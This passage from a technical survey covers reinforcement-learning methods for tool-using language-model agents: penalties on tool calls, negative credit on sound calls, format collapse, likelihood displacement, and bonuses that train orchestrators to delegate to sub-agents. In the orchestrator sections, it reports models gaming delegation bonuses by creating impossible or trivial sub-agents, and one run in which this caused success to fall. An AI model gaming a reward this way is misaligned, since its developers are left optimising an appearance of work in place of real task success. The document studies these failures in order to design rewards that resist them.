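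The experiments also do not establish which part of CARE-PO prevents the collapse. Ye and colleagues removed the penalty for missing evidence only from the 9-billion-parameter model, which had not collapsed under OTC-PO either. Calls then rose from 3.4 to 4.0 and success barely changed, so in that test the penalty mainly shortened failing rollouts. They did not test the fixed budget and the added rollout separately.

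### Charging more on easy questions

Other methods keep a target based on the policy's own rollouts but penalize tool calls less on hard questions. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization). EAPO samples 16 rollouts per question and forbids tools in at least two of them, by changing the prompt and blocking any call the model still attempts. These rollouts test whether the model can solve the question without tools, which ordinary sampling rarely reveals once a model calls a tool almost every time.

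EAPO then gives each rollout an efficiency factor based on its number of calls $c_i$ and the fewest calls in any correct rollout, $c_{\min}$:

$$\varepsilon_i = e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}$$

It multiplies the original reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $d$ is the question's difficulty, the share of the 16 rollouts that failed. Take a rollout with an efficiency factor of 0.5. If only 10% of the group succeeds, the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If 90% succeeds, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The same extra calls cost 5% of the reward on the hard question and 45% on the easy one. At the setting Chen and colleagues used, $\beta = 1$, a single surplus call already brings the efficiency factor down to 0.37.

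The weighting also delays the penalty. Early in training most rollouts fail, so almost every question counts as difficult and the policy can learn to use the tool with little penalty. In Chen and colleagues' tests, runs with different values of $\beta$ performed about the same for roughly the first 25 steps. Later, a moderate penalty helped, but a large one lowered accuracy.

Across nine benchmarks, EAPO improved the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.3% over GRPO, or about 4 points, and cut calls by 18%. The penalty seems to have contributed to both. Without it, exact matches on HotpotQA, another set of multi-fact questions, fell from 42.5% to 39.0% and calls rose from 2.0 to 3.5. But EAPO also gives extra weight to tokens the model was unsure of in correct rollouts, and removing that weighting lowered accuracy by a similar amount on one of the two benchmarks tested and by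 more on the other.

EAPO has less protection against a full collapse than CARE-PO because it guarantees that every group contains rollouts without tools but doesn't guarantee any with tools. The forced tool-free rollouts also give the model more chances to guess correctly, which sets $c_{\min}$ to zero. Difficulty weighting reduces this effect, since $d$ stays high after a single lucky guess on a hard question. Chen and colleagues report no collapse.

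#### When every answer is right

On easy questions, a penalty on the number of tool calls can cause a problem that Fang and Sun (2026) call sign reversal in *AdaTIR*. If every rollout in a group is correct, the penalty alone determines the advantages, so training makes the correct solutions with more calls less likely, however small the penalty is. A penalty for failed calls likewise determines the advantages when every rollout is wrong.

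Fang and Sun's remedy is to calculate one advantage for accuracy and another for efficiency, then limit the second by the size of the first:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} + r_i\,\beta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(A_i^{\text{eff}},\, -\delta|A_i^{\text{acc}}| - \eta,\; \delta|A_i^{\text{acc}}| + \eta\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the penalty applies only to right answers. It also applies only to questions where more than 20% of the group's answers are right. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.99$, a right answer in a mixed group keeps at least about a tenth of its accuracy advantage, apart from the small constant $\eta$. In a group where every answer is right, the efficiency term can't exceed $\beta\eta$.

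They compared this with putting the same penalty straight into the reward, on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that could make at most one call.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Calls | AIME 2025 | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 26.7% | 0.90 | 26.7% | 0.97 |
| Penalty in the reward | 30.0% | 0.33 | 20.0% | 0.27 |
| Limited penalty | 33.3% | 0.50 | 26.7% | 0.70 |

The accuracies differ by one or two problems out of 30. The training curves are more informative because the run with the unlimited penalty broke down near step 1,100, when its gradients exploded, while the other run stayed stable.

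Near-zero tool use was the right result for Fang and Sun's 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its calls per problem fell from 0.83 to 0.02, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. The same model still made 1.45 calls per problem on AIME 2024, so it had learned where the tool was worth using. It also did better than the GRPO model when Fang and Sun disabled the tool.

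### Flat charges that did little harm

Zeng and colleagues used a much simpler penalty. A correct answer earned +1 minus 0.05 per call, for up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer earned −1. They used this reward to further train models that had already finished reinforcement learning with the tool, and the 7-billion-parameter model's tool turns fell by 59.4%, from 6.83 to 2.77.

They describe accuracy as preserved, which is roughly true. The average over three mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.1 points for this model and rose slightly for one with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 40.0% to 35.8%, but the test has 30 problems, so the drop amounts to little more than one problem.

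Several details probably made this penalty mild. A right answer with 16 calls still earned a reward of 0.2, compared with −1 for a wrong answer. A call raised the expected reward if it increased the chance of a right answer by more than about 2.6% of its current value, for example from 90% to 92.4%. The model had already learned to use the interpreter, so it didn't face the penalty while its calls were still clumsy. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The penalty was therefore never the whole training signal, whereas in sign reversal it is.

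OTC-PO's own penalty has also improved accuracy in a different setting. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables. Adding the OTC efficiency term to its reward raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two benchmarks. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and responses became half as long. The test prompt encouraged tool use, which may have made the model trained without the term look worse than it would in normal use. Still, the result shows that the penalty doesn't always cause harm, even though the same formula preceded the collapse at 27 billion parameters.

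#### Budgets that grow with the task

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, allow some surplus calls before charging for any. Their models complete tasks in simulated services such as banking, email and travel booking, and each training task has a reference solution. Other parts of the reward pay for covering the steps of that solution, which encourages extra calls. To counter this, they add

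$$R_{\text{eff}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil 0.5\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of calls and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the reference solution. A four-call task has a budget of six, so the model can make two exploratory calls for free.

They retrained Qwen3-4B without the penalty, and again with a flat budget equal to the reference number.

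| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues credit the adaptive budget with about 9 points, the sum of the changes on three benchmarks when they replaced it with a flat budget. Removing the penalty lowered the total by about 6 points. On two of the three benchmarks, a penalty without slack did worse than no penalty.

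The size of the effect is uncertain. When the same model was trained on data from a different teacher, its score on the first benchmark fell by 6.4 points, about as much as with the flat budget. The flat penalty is also tiny relative to the total reward, which can reach 1.3. After weighting, two surplus calls on a four-call task lower the reward by less than 0.04. The penalty could have a large influence only in groups where the rollouts otherwise earned nearly equal rewards.

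### Which penalties are safe

A wrong answer should never get a higher reward for using fewer tool calls. Most of the methods above meet this condition by multiplying the penalty by correctness or applying it only to correct answers. The condition is not enough to prevent collapse, since OTC-PO meets it and still collapsed.

Penalties also differ in how they reward a correct answer that made only the calls its question needs. With a fixed budget or some slack, that answer keeps its full reward throughout training. If the target is instead the fewest calls in any of the policy's correct answers, a single correct guess made with fewer calls can lower that reward. A moving target doesn't always lead to collapse, as EAPO and the smaller OTC-PO models show, but it sets no level at which the penalty stops favoring fewer calls.

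The size of the penalty per call is a less reliable guide to tool use under GRPO than Srinivasan's PPO experiments suggest. In that toy environment, the size of the penalty determined how much the agent used its tools. Under GRPO, even a small penalty can dominate the training signal once all the answers in a group are correct. Discarding those groups, as DAPO does, or limiting the efficiency term, as Fang and Sun do, addresses this problem directly.

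Timing also matters, because penalizing tool calls while a model is still learning to use the tool can lead it into the training trap. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by training the skill first, and EAPO does something similar by keeping the penalty small while most answers are wrong. No experiment has varied these features one at a time in a model known to collapse, so their relative importance is still a matter of judgement.

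The fixed budgets also require more preparation. CARE-PO needs a successful rollout for every training task, and Abdelaziz and colleagues need a reference solution. If nobody has solved a task yet, a developer can estimate how many calls are enough only from the policy's own successes, which will include lucky guesses early in training.

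## Correct tool calls penalised for wrong final answers

In the zoom experiments, an outcome reward alone led a model to stop calling its tool. Under the same kind of reward, tool calls can also get worse while their number stays roughly the same. Before blaming a shaping term for a loss of tool skill, researchers therefore need to rule out that the outcome reward alone would have caused it.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, give an example in which a model had to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. The model took a sensible first step by searching for the man's father, and found him, but then gave the father's name as its answer. Because the whole rollout shared one negative advantage, training made the search less likely too.

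The penalty on a correct search should partly even out over many rollouts, because the same search also appears in rollouts that end correctly. But a group usually has only about eight rollouts, and the wrong ones often contain more tool use than the right ones.

### When tool credit turns negative

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how these rewards and penalties add up. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and a reward that depended only on the final answer. Validation accuracy peaked at 38.95% at step 200 and fell to 26.64% by step 500, compared with 35% for a reference without the tool.

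| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a tool call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per right rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The rate of tool use rose slightly, while the success rate of the calls fell by 21 points. A developer who tracked only the rate of tool use would have missed this decline.

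The explanation centres on tool credit, the sum of the advantages that fall on the tokens forming tool calls. The run used a multi-turn version of GRPO, which counts each rollout's reward once per turn when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. For a group with both right and wrong answers, tool credit is then

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i A_i = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}\right)$$

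Here $m_i$ is the number of tool tokens in rollout $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote. The averages $\bar{m}^{+}$ and $\bar{m}^{-}$ are the mean numbers of tool tokens per turn in right and wrong rollouts. Since $M$, $\sigma$ and $N$ are positive, tool credit is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn than right ones. The share of right answers affects only the size of the credit.

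Suppose a group has three correct rollouts, each with 2 turns and 20 tool tokens, and one wrong rollout with 4 turns and 80 tool tokens. Six of the ten turns belong to correct rollouts, so the mean reward across turns is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

| Rollout | Turns | Tool tokens | Advantage | Tool tokens × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (each of three) | 2 | 20 | +0.82 | +16.3 |
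| Wrong | 4 | 80 | −1.22 | −98.0 |
| Whole group | 10 | 60 + 80 = 140 | | −49.0 |

Before division by $N$, tool credit is about −49, although three of the four answers are right. The advantages balance when each turn counts once, with six turns at +0.82 and four at −1.22. Tool credit is negative because the wrong rollout has 20 tool tokens per turn and the right ones have 10. At 10 per turn, the wrong rollout would have 40 tool tokens instead of 80, and the total would be exactly zero.

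Ordinary GRPO counts each rollout's reward once, however many turns it has. If all tokens still have equal weight, the sign of the total depends on the number of tool tokens per rollout, here 20 against 80, and the total is about −104. So the multi-turn version's normalisation doesn't cause the problem.

In the real run, wrong rollouts averaged 24 more tool tokens per turn than right ones during the first 200 steps and 122 more after that. Tool credit was negative in 80.8% of the 500 batches. High accuracy did not prevent the gap, which was 138 tokens at step 300 on another dataset where the model got 78% of its training problems right.

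Negative tool credit can't cause the decline by itself, though, because wrong rollouts already had more tool tokens per turn in 173 of the first 200 batches, when accuracy was still rising. Perhaps the effect only does damage once the gap is large. The total also combines the penalty on sound calls with the penalty on broken calls, which are common in wrong rollouts and which training should discourage.

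### Long rollouts and retries

The way training weights rollouts can make the credit for tool calls more negative. The run gave every token equal weight, as many current implementations do, so a rollout of 1,200 tokens counted six times as much as one of 200. The alternative is to average over the tokens in each rollout first, then weight all rollouts equally.

Suppose each right rollout in the example has 200 tokens and the wrong one has 1,200. With equal weight per token, tool credit is −49/1,800, or −0.027. With equal weight per rollout, it is +0.041, because the wrong rollout's length no longer gives it extra weight and tool calls make up a tenth of each right rollout but only a fifteenth of the wrong one.

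In 73.6% of the 500 batches, tool credit was positive with equal weight per rollout and negative with equal weight per token. The reverse was true in 1.0%. Credit was negative in 8.2% of batches with equal weight per rollout and in 80.8% with equal weight per token, so most of the negative signs in this run came from length weighting. Both calculations use the same rollouts, so they don't establish that a run trained with equal weight per rollout would have kept its skill.

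Retries add to the imbalance. At step 500, the model made another call in its next turn 11.9% of the time after its first call succeeded and 89.4% of the time after it failed. It wrote a median of 107 further tokens after a success and 2,048 after a failure. Developers usually want a model to retry after an error, but if the rollout ends in a wrong answer, every retry receives the same negative advantage as the failed call, even a retry that fixes the error. All four models the researchers checked on mathematics retried more often in wrong rollouts than in right ones.

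This could become a feedback loop. Worse calls cause more errors and retries, which add tool tokens to rollouts with wrong final answers. Tool credit then becomes more negative, which makes the calls worse again. The measurements are consistent with such a loop, but also with a decline that started for some other reason, because failing calls lead to retries in either case.

### Why the calls got worse but not rarer

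Negative credit on tool calls did not change how often the model called the tool, possibly because it affected the code in the calls instead. A call consists of an opening marker followed by code, and lowering the probability of one token raises the probability of others at the same position. When training penalises the code in a sound call, some of that probability moves to other code the model could have written after the same marker. Much of that code may be worse, so the model would call the tool as often as before but less skilfully. The paper doesn't test this directly. Its prompt also told the model to run code at least once before answering, which may have kept the call rate up.

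The prompt wasn't always enough to get a model to call tools. The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with another method, ReTool, again rewarding only the final answer. Over the first 100 steps, only 1.5% of its rollouts contained a tool call, though 79% of the calls it made ran successfully. So rewarding only final answers can lead models to abandon tools in one setting and make frequent bad calls in another.

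### TACA, a correction in three parts

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), which keeps the outcome reward but changes how the model learns from its tool calls.

The first part of TACA, Advantage Projection, raises the average advantage over tool tokens to zero if it is negative and leaves it unchanged if it is positive. In the worked example, the average over the 140 tool tokens is −0.35, so TACA adds 0.35 to each token. Tool tokens in right rollouts go from +0.82 to +1.17, and those in the wrong rollout go from −1.22 to −0.87, so the gap between them stays at 2.04.

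The shift doesn't distinguish good calls from bad ones in a wrong rollout, so it helps both equally. It also applies when tool credit is negative for a good reason, such as the tool lowering accuracy.

The second part, Decision Contrast, partly deals with that problem. It compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool, $\bar{R}_T$, with that of rollouts that answered directly, $\bar{R}_N$, on the same question:

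$$U = \frac{n}{n + \eta}\left(\bar{R}_T - \bar{R}_N\right)$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller set and $\eta$ reduces the correction when that set is small. TACA adds a multiple of $U$ to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. Suppose six of eight rollouts use the tool and half of them are right, while both direct answers are wrong. The difference is 0.5, and with $\eta = 2$ the correction is 0.25 in favour of the tool. If direct answers did better, the correction would go the other way. If all eight rollouts made the same choice, it would be zero, so this part can't revive a tool that the model has completely abandoned.

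The third part, Supervised Replay, stores tool calls from rollouts that ended in a correct answer and trains the model to reproduce them. The store drops its oldest calls only when new ones replace them, so it would still hold examples if the model stopped making calls. However, because it selects calls by whether the final answer was correct, it can also include failed calls that the model ignored.

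The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 46.0% |

TACA also raised the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 56.8% to 67.2%. On a coding benchmark, the average score rose from 42.0 to 53.7. The score on one of the benchmark's four problem sources rose from exactly 25 to exactly 50, which suggests that this source has few problems. Scores on the other three rose by about 7 points on average.

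These gains support the method more strongly than the diagnosis. In the main comparison, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with multi-turn GRPO still scored higher than the one trained without tools (39.9% against 36.4%), so it had not declined as the diagnosed run had. The published training curves for TACA cover the first 100 steps of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the diagnosed run declined after step 200.

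Removing any one of the three parts lowered the smaller model's average by about 3 points, to between 30.2% and 30.6%. More than half of the gain therefore required all three. The ablations don't include a run with Advantage Projection alone, which would be the most direct test of whether negative tool credit causes the harm. The researchers used a single random seed and no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

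### Control tokens that hide an intact skill

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* argues instead that the model keeps its skill but loses the format it needs to demonstrate it. The researchers trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise.

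Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart at first, but fragments of the tool-call markers then began to appear inside its replies. Eventually, most outputs consisted of a marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn, because the probability of these control tokens had risen so far that they crowded out all others. Such outputs earn no reward, so the model had not converged on a wrong optimum. The study documents the rise in probability more clearly than its cause.

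The researchers checked whether the models still had the skill by testing them on ACEBench, which has different tools, in both the familiar call format and a new one.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B after | Familiar format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, collapsed | 0% | 24.8% |
| Interleaved training on reference solutions | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| Interleaved training with written analyses | 25.8% | 12.0% |

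The collapsed model scored 0% in the format it had trained with but nearly matched the untrained model in a new format, which is good evidence that the collapse was specific to the format. The skill was intact only in the sense that the model kept roughly the ability it had before training, with no sign of improvement. That ability was also fairly basic, since every model, including the untrained one, scored 0% on the multi-turn tasks in the new format.

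The remedy was to alternate reinforcement learning with supervised training, a method called interleaved supervised training. One version used reference solutions to tasks that the model had failed in every rollout. Another added GPT-5-mini's written analyses of the model's rollouts. The scores below are averages on the leaderboard tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
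| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with a reference solution in each group | 1.5% | 0% |
| Interleaved, reference solutions | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Interleaved, with written analyses | 25.8% | 19.5% |

Both interleaved versions prevented the collapse, but they made the model depend on the format it was trained on. In the new format, their scores fell to 8.8% and 12.0%, well below the collapsed model's. They also scored below the untrained model on new tools in the training format. For Qwen3, supervised training alone already reached 20%, so the interleaved reinforcement learning added little.

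Two other rows in the table relate to remedies from earlier sections. CARE-PO adds a known successful rollout to every group, and its tool use did not collapse. A similar addition failed here, but this experiment used smaller models and handled the added rollout's advantage differently. A warm start helped Qwen2.5 but not Qwen3. The researchers attribute Qwen3's collapse to a mismatch in the prompts, which included an empty reasoning block during reinforcement learning but not in the supervised examples. It would be easy to mistake a formatting problem like this for a failure of the reward.

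### Search agents that lose confidence in right answers

A third explanation concerns the probability the model gives to its own correct rollouts. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used an outcome reward to train four Qwen2.5 models to use a search engine. With plain GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps. Jin and colleagues' score of 39.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model had made outcome rewards look dependable for text search, but by this account it came from the best checkpoint before a collapse.

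Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to lazy likelihood displacement. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduced the term for training on a single response without tools. It means that a correct response $y^+$ to a prompt $x$ gains almost no probability from training, or loses some:

$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

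where $\epsilon$ is zero or a small positive number. GRPO is supposed to raise this probability. In the search runs it stayed flat at first while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly, and the reward was still rising. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and the reward collapsed.

Training on a right answer can make that answer less likely, because right and wrong rollouts in a group often begin in nearly the same way. By step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a right rollout's search. Penalising the wrong rollout also lowers the probability of the search they share. The effect is strongest when the model gave the wrong rollout a low probability, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. Search results make low probabilities more common, because they add text to the context that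 the model wouldn't have written.

Deng and colleagues tested this one question at a time. They made a single GRPO update to a checkpoint on one question, measured how the probability of that question's correct rollouts changed, and then reset the model. For checkpoints between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered that probability on more than half of the questions. This is more direct evidence than a pair of training curves because the measured rollouts were the same ones used in the update.

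Their remedy, LLDS, adds a cost when an update makes a rollout with a zero or positive advantage less likely. It applies only to actions whose total probability fell, and each token in such an action costs

$$\lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \ln \pi_{\text{old}} - \ln \pi_{\text{new}}\right)$$

before averaging. For a 3-billion-parameter model, a weight $\lambda$ of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while 0.2 prevented it. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 39.6% to 48.3% for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and from 33.6% to 44.1% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The small base model still searched only once per question. It improved further, from 36.0% to 44.0%, when Deng and colleagues weakened the protection of its final-answer tokens so that it wouldn't settle on an answer too early.

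The stability result is convincing, but the accuracy gains are probably partly due to a weak baseline. Ma, Yang and colleagues trained the same two instruction-tuned models with GRPO and an outcome reward, using different settings, and reached 46.9% and 42.3% on the same seven sets without LLDS. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* proposes another cause of collapse in search agents, a steep fall in the ratios of new to old token probabilities that cancels the gradient updates.

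### Scoring each call separately

A single reward for the whole rollout penalises good calls when the final answer is wrong, so an obvious remedy is to score each call separately. Ma, Yang and colleagues trained a tool-call reward model to do this, using 10,000 rollouts in which DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had labelled each call as necessary or unnecessary and as well or badly made. A call scored 1 only if it was both necessary and well made. Human annotators judged 89% of a sample of these labels correct on each criterion.

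In the GRPO version, the call scores enter the advantage with a weight of 0.01, which is too small to undo the penalty on a good call. For example, a call with a normalised score of +1 in a rollout with an outcome advantage of −1.22 still gets a total of about −1.21. The scores matter more in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because they are the only signal in those groups. The gains were modest, from 42.3% to 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter search model and from 46.9% to 48.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

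A larger weight did not help. With GRPO, a weight of 0.1 brought the smaller model's accuracy back to 42.4%. With PPO, accuracy was 32.8% without the scores, 34.9% with the best weight, and 30.6% with a weight of 0.3.

Scoring calls is itself a form of intermediate reward, and it also had side effects. When the researchers normalised all the call scores in a group together, the model made fewer calls per question (2.36) than when they normalised each turn separately (2.72). Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier errors, so normalising them together penalised long sequences of calls. When the score covered only how well the model made a call, not whether the call was necessary, the model made almost four searches per question and its accuracy fell to 31.1%.

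### Telling the explanations apart

These failures look similar on a reward curve, but they should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What the logs would show | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tool credit | Readable calls fail more often, and wrong rollouts fill up with retries | Shift negative tool credit to zero and change nothing else |
| Control-token spike | The software can no longer read the calls | Test the same checkpoint in a different call format |
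| Likelihood displacement | Correct rollouts become less probable while the reward still rises | Add a cost for those falls in probability only |
| Shaping | Tool skill falls only in runs with the added term | Train with the outcome reward alone from the same starting model |

The first and third explanations overlap, since in both, wrong answers make good calls less likely. But negative tool credit requires wrong rollouts to contain more tool tokens than right ones, per turn or per rollout depending on the version of GRPO, while likelihood displacement requires only that right and wrong rollouts resemble each other. In the search runs, response length and the rate of valid searches stayed nearly constant while the model's uncertainty rose sharply, so extra tool use probably didn't cause that collapse. Calculating tool credit for those runs would settle this.

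A control-token spike can also be the last stage of another failure, because a model that assigns less and less probability to its calls may end up writing broken markers. If correct rollouts lose probability long before the format breaks, the spike is more likely a symptom. None of these studies tried another's remedy on its own failing run, so the explanations have not been compared on the same data.

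To check whether shaping adds to the harm, a developer can start by recalculating the advantages of saved rollouts from the outcome reward alone. Suppose the wrong rollout in the worked example had also lost 0.4 points for two failed calls. Its reward would drop from 0 to −0.4, but the advantages would still be +0.82 and −1.22 because normalisation cancels the difference. Tool credit would still be −49, so the penalty would have done no additional harm in that group.

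This calculation can't fully rule out the shaping term as a cause, since the term may have influenced which rollouts the model produced. Ruling it out requires a second training run without the term, ideally with several seeds. A stronger KL penalty stabilised Sun and Kazakov's command-variety run, but without such checks, a developer could easily have blamed the bonus for the instability.

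## An orchestrator that does not delegate to sub-agents

A tool call can also hand work to another language model. The model that splits up the task is the orchestrator, and the models that work on the parts are its sub-agents. Sub-agents can save time by working in parallel, and each starts with an empty context. But an orchestrator that splits a task badly or writes vague instructions may do worse than one that works alone. Early training can therefore discourage delegation, just as it discouraged zooming in Su and colleagues' vision model.

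Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to prevent this failure to delegate when it trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). In Agent Swarm mode, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents that make up to 1,500 tool calls, according to the launch post on the Kimi website. Moonshot calls the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

### Training only the orchestrator

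PARL trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in training, and the training objective excludes their text. The orchestrator treats their answers like the results of any other tool.

Freezing the sub-agents simplifies credit assignment. The final answer can be right even when some sub-agents failed, and a wrong answer may be the fault of only one sub-agent out of twenty. If all twenty learned from the shared result, training would penalise the other nineteen for that failure. With frozen sub-agents, only the orchestrator's decisions receive credit, and the sub-agents don't change while it learns what they can do. The problem in the previous section remains, because the orchestrator can still be penalised for a sensible split when a sub-agent fails.

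The alternative is to train the sub-agents too and score each one on its own subtask. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to play every role, including sub-agents that create their own sub-agents. In a crafting game, the model succeeded on 89% of tasks when sub-agents received separate scores and 79% when they all received the reward for the original task. Scoring sub-agents separately requires a way to check every subtask. The game provides one, but for research questions and long documents the researchers had to use another model as a judge.

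### Serial collapse and the two bonuses

Moonshot uses the term "serial collapse" for when an orchestrator does all the work itself even though it could use sub-agents. Moonshot describes this as a local optimum in training. The Kimi post calls it "a common failure mode", but Moonshot's account of PARL includes no training curve from a run that collapsed.

To encourage delegation, PARL adds two terms to the reward for task performance:

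$$r_{\text{PARL}} = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures how well the system solved the task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two bonuses.

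On its own, the creation bonus would reward the orchestrator for creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added the finish bonus to prevent it. The report doesn't give exact formulas for either bonus, so the table below uses invented numbers. In the table, each sub-agent adds 0.1 to $r_{\text{parallel}}$, up to a maximum of 1, and both weights are 0.3.

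| Behaviour | Right answers | Subtasks finished | Reward with creation bonus | Reward with both bonuses | Reward with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 useful subtasks | 70% | 90% | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| 10 impossible subtasks | 60% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 10 trivial subtasks | 60% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

With only the creation bonus, the orchestrator earns more for ten impossible subtasks than for three useful ones. The finish bonus reverses that order, but ten trivial subtasks, such as repeating a sentence, now earn the most because the bonus rewards finished subtasks whether or not they were worth assigning.

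The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for speedup over working serially. Under that description, trivial subtasks would earn much less reward. However, Moonshot calls the term an "instantiation reward", which suggests that it rewards creating sub-agents whether or not they save time.

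Gandhi and colleagues saw an orchestrator exploit trivial subtasks when they compared two bonuses in the crafting game, both with a weight of 0.4. One was based on the number of sub-agents that succeeded, and the other on the share that succeeded. When the bonus depended on the number, the model created more and more sub-agents for easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after step 40. When it depended on the share, training remained stable.

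The difference arises because the bonus for the number of successes can reward a failed task more than a solved one. A model that fails its task but creates four successful sub-agents earns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, while a model that solves the task with the help of one sub-agent earns only 1.4. Under the bonus for the share of successes, the failed attempt earns 0.4. One trivial subtask still earns the full bonus, but these runs lasted only 50 steps, so longer runs might have exposed this smaller loophole.

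### Reducing both weights to zero

Moonshot reduces both weights to zero during training, so the final policy optimises only task performance. With both weights at zero, useful delegation earns the most reward in the table, and creating trivial subtasks earns no more than working alone.

The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the bonuses end before it can split tasks well. If they last too long, it may learn to create needless sub-agents, and removing the bonuses doesn't penalise that habit. Moonshot doesn't publish the bonuses' starting weights or the schedule for removing them.

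The effect of gradual annealing also depends on how the algorithm computes advantages. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the size of a bonus when all the answers in a group are equally good. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's mean without this division, so the advantage shrinks with the bonus. If one of eight equally good rollouts earns a delegation bonus of 0.3, its advantage is about 0.26, and with a bonus of 0.003 it is about 0.0026. A developer who copied the annealing but used standard GRPO might see little change in such groups until the weight reached exactly zero.

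### Critical steps

PARL also limits how long a task may take, using a measure that favours parallel work. It counts critical steps, meaning the steps on the slowest path through the task:

$$C = \sum_t \bigl(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\bigr)$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator itself takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $s_{t,i}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes. Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage counts toward the total. If three sub-agents work in parallel and take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 10 steps plus the orchestrator's one, or 11. If the orchestrator ran them one after another in separate stages, the total would be 5 + 7 + 11 = 23. If the same work were split more evenly among the parallel sub-agents, into 6, 7 and 7 steps, the total would be only 8.

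Moonshot combined this limit with training tasks that are hard for one agent to finish within it, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts don't tell the model to delegate, but delegating on these tasks should earn more reward even without a bonus, so the model is more likely to keep delegating when the weights reach zero.

Unlike a penalty on the number of calls, the limit on critical steps doesn't discourage extra sub-agents, because it measures waiting time rather than total computation. In the example, the number of critical steps would stay at 11 with a fourth sub-agent that takes one step, or with a hundred sub-agents that take ten steps each.

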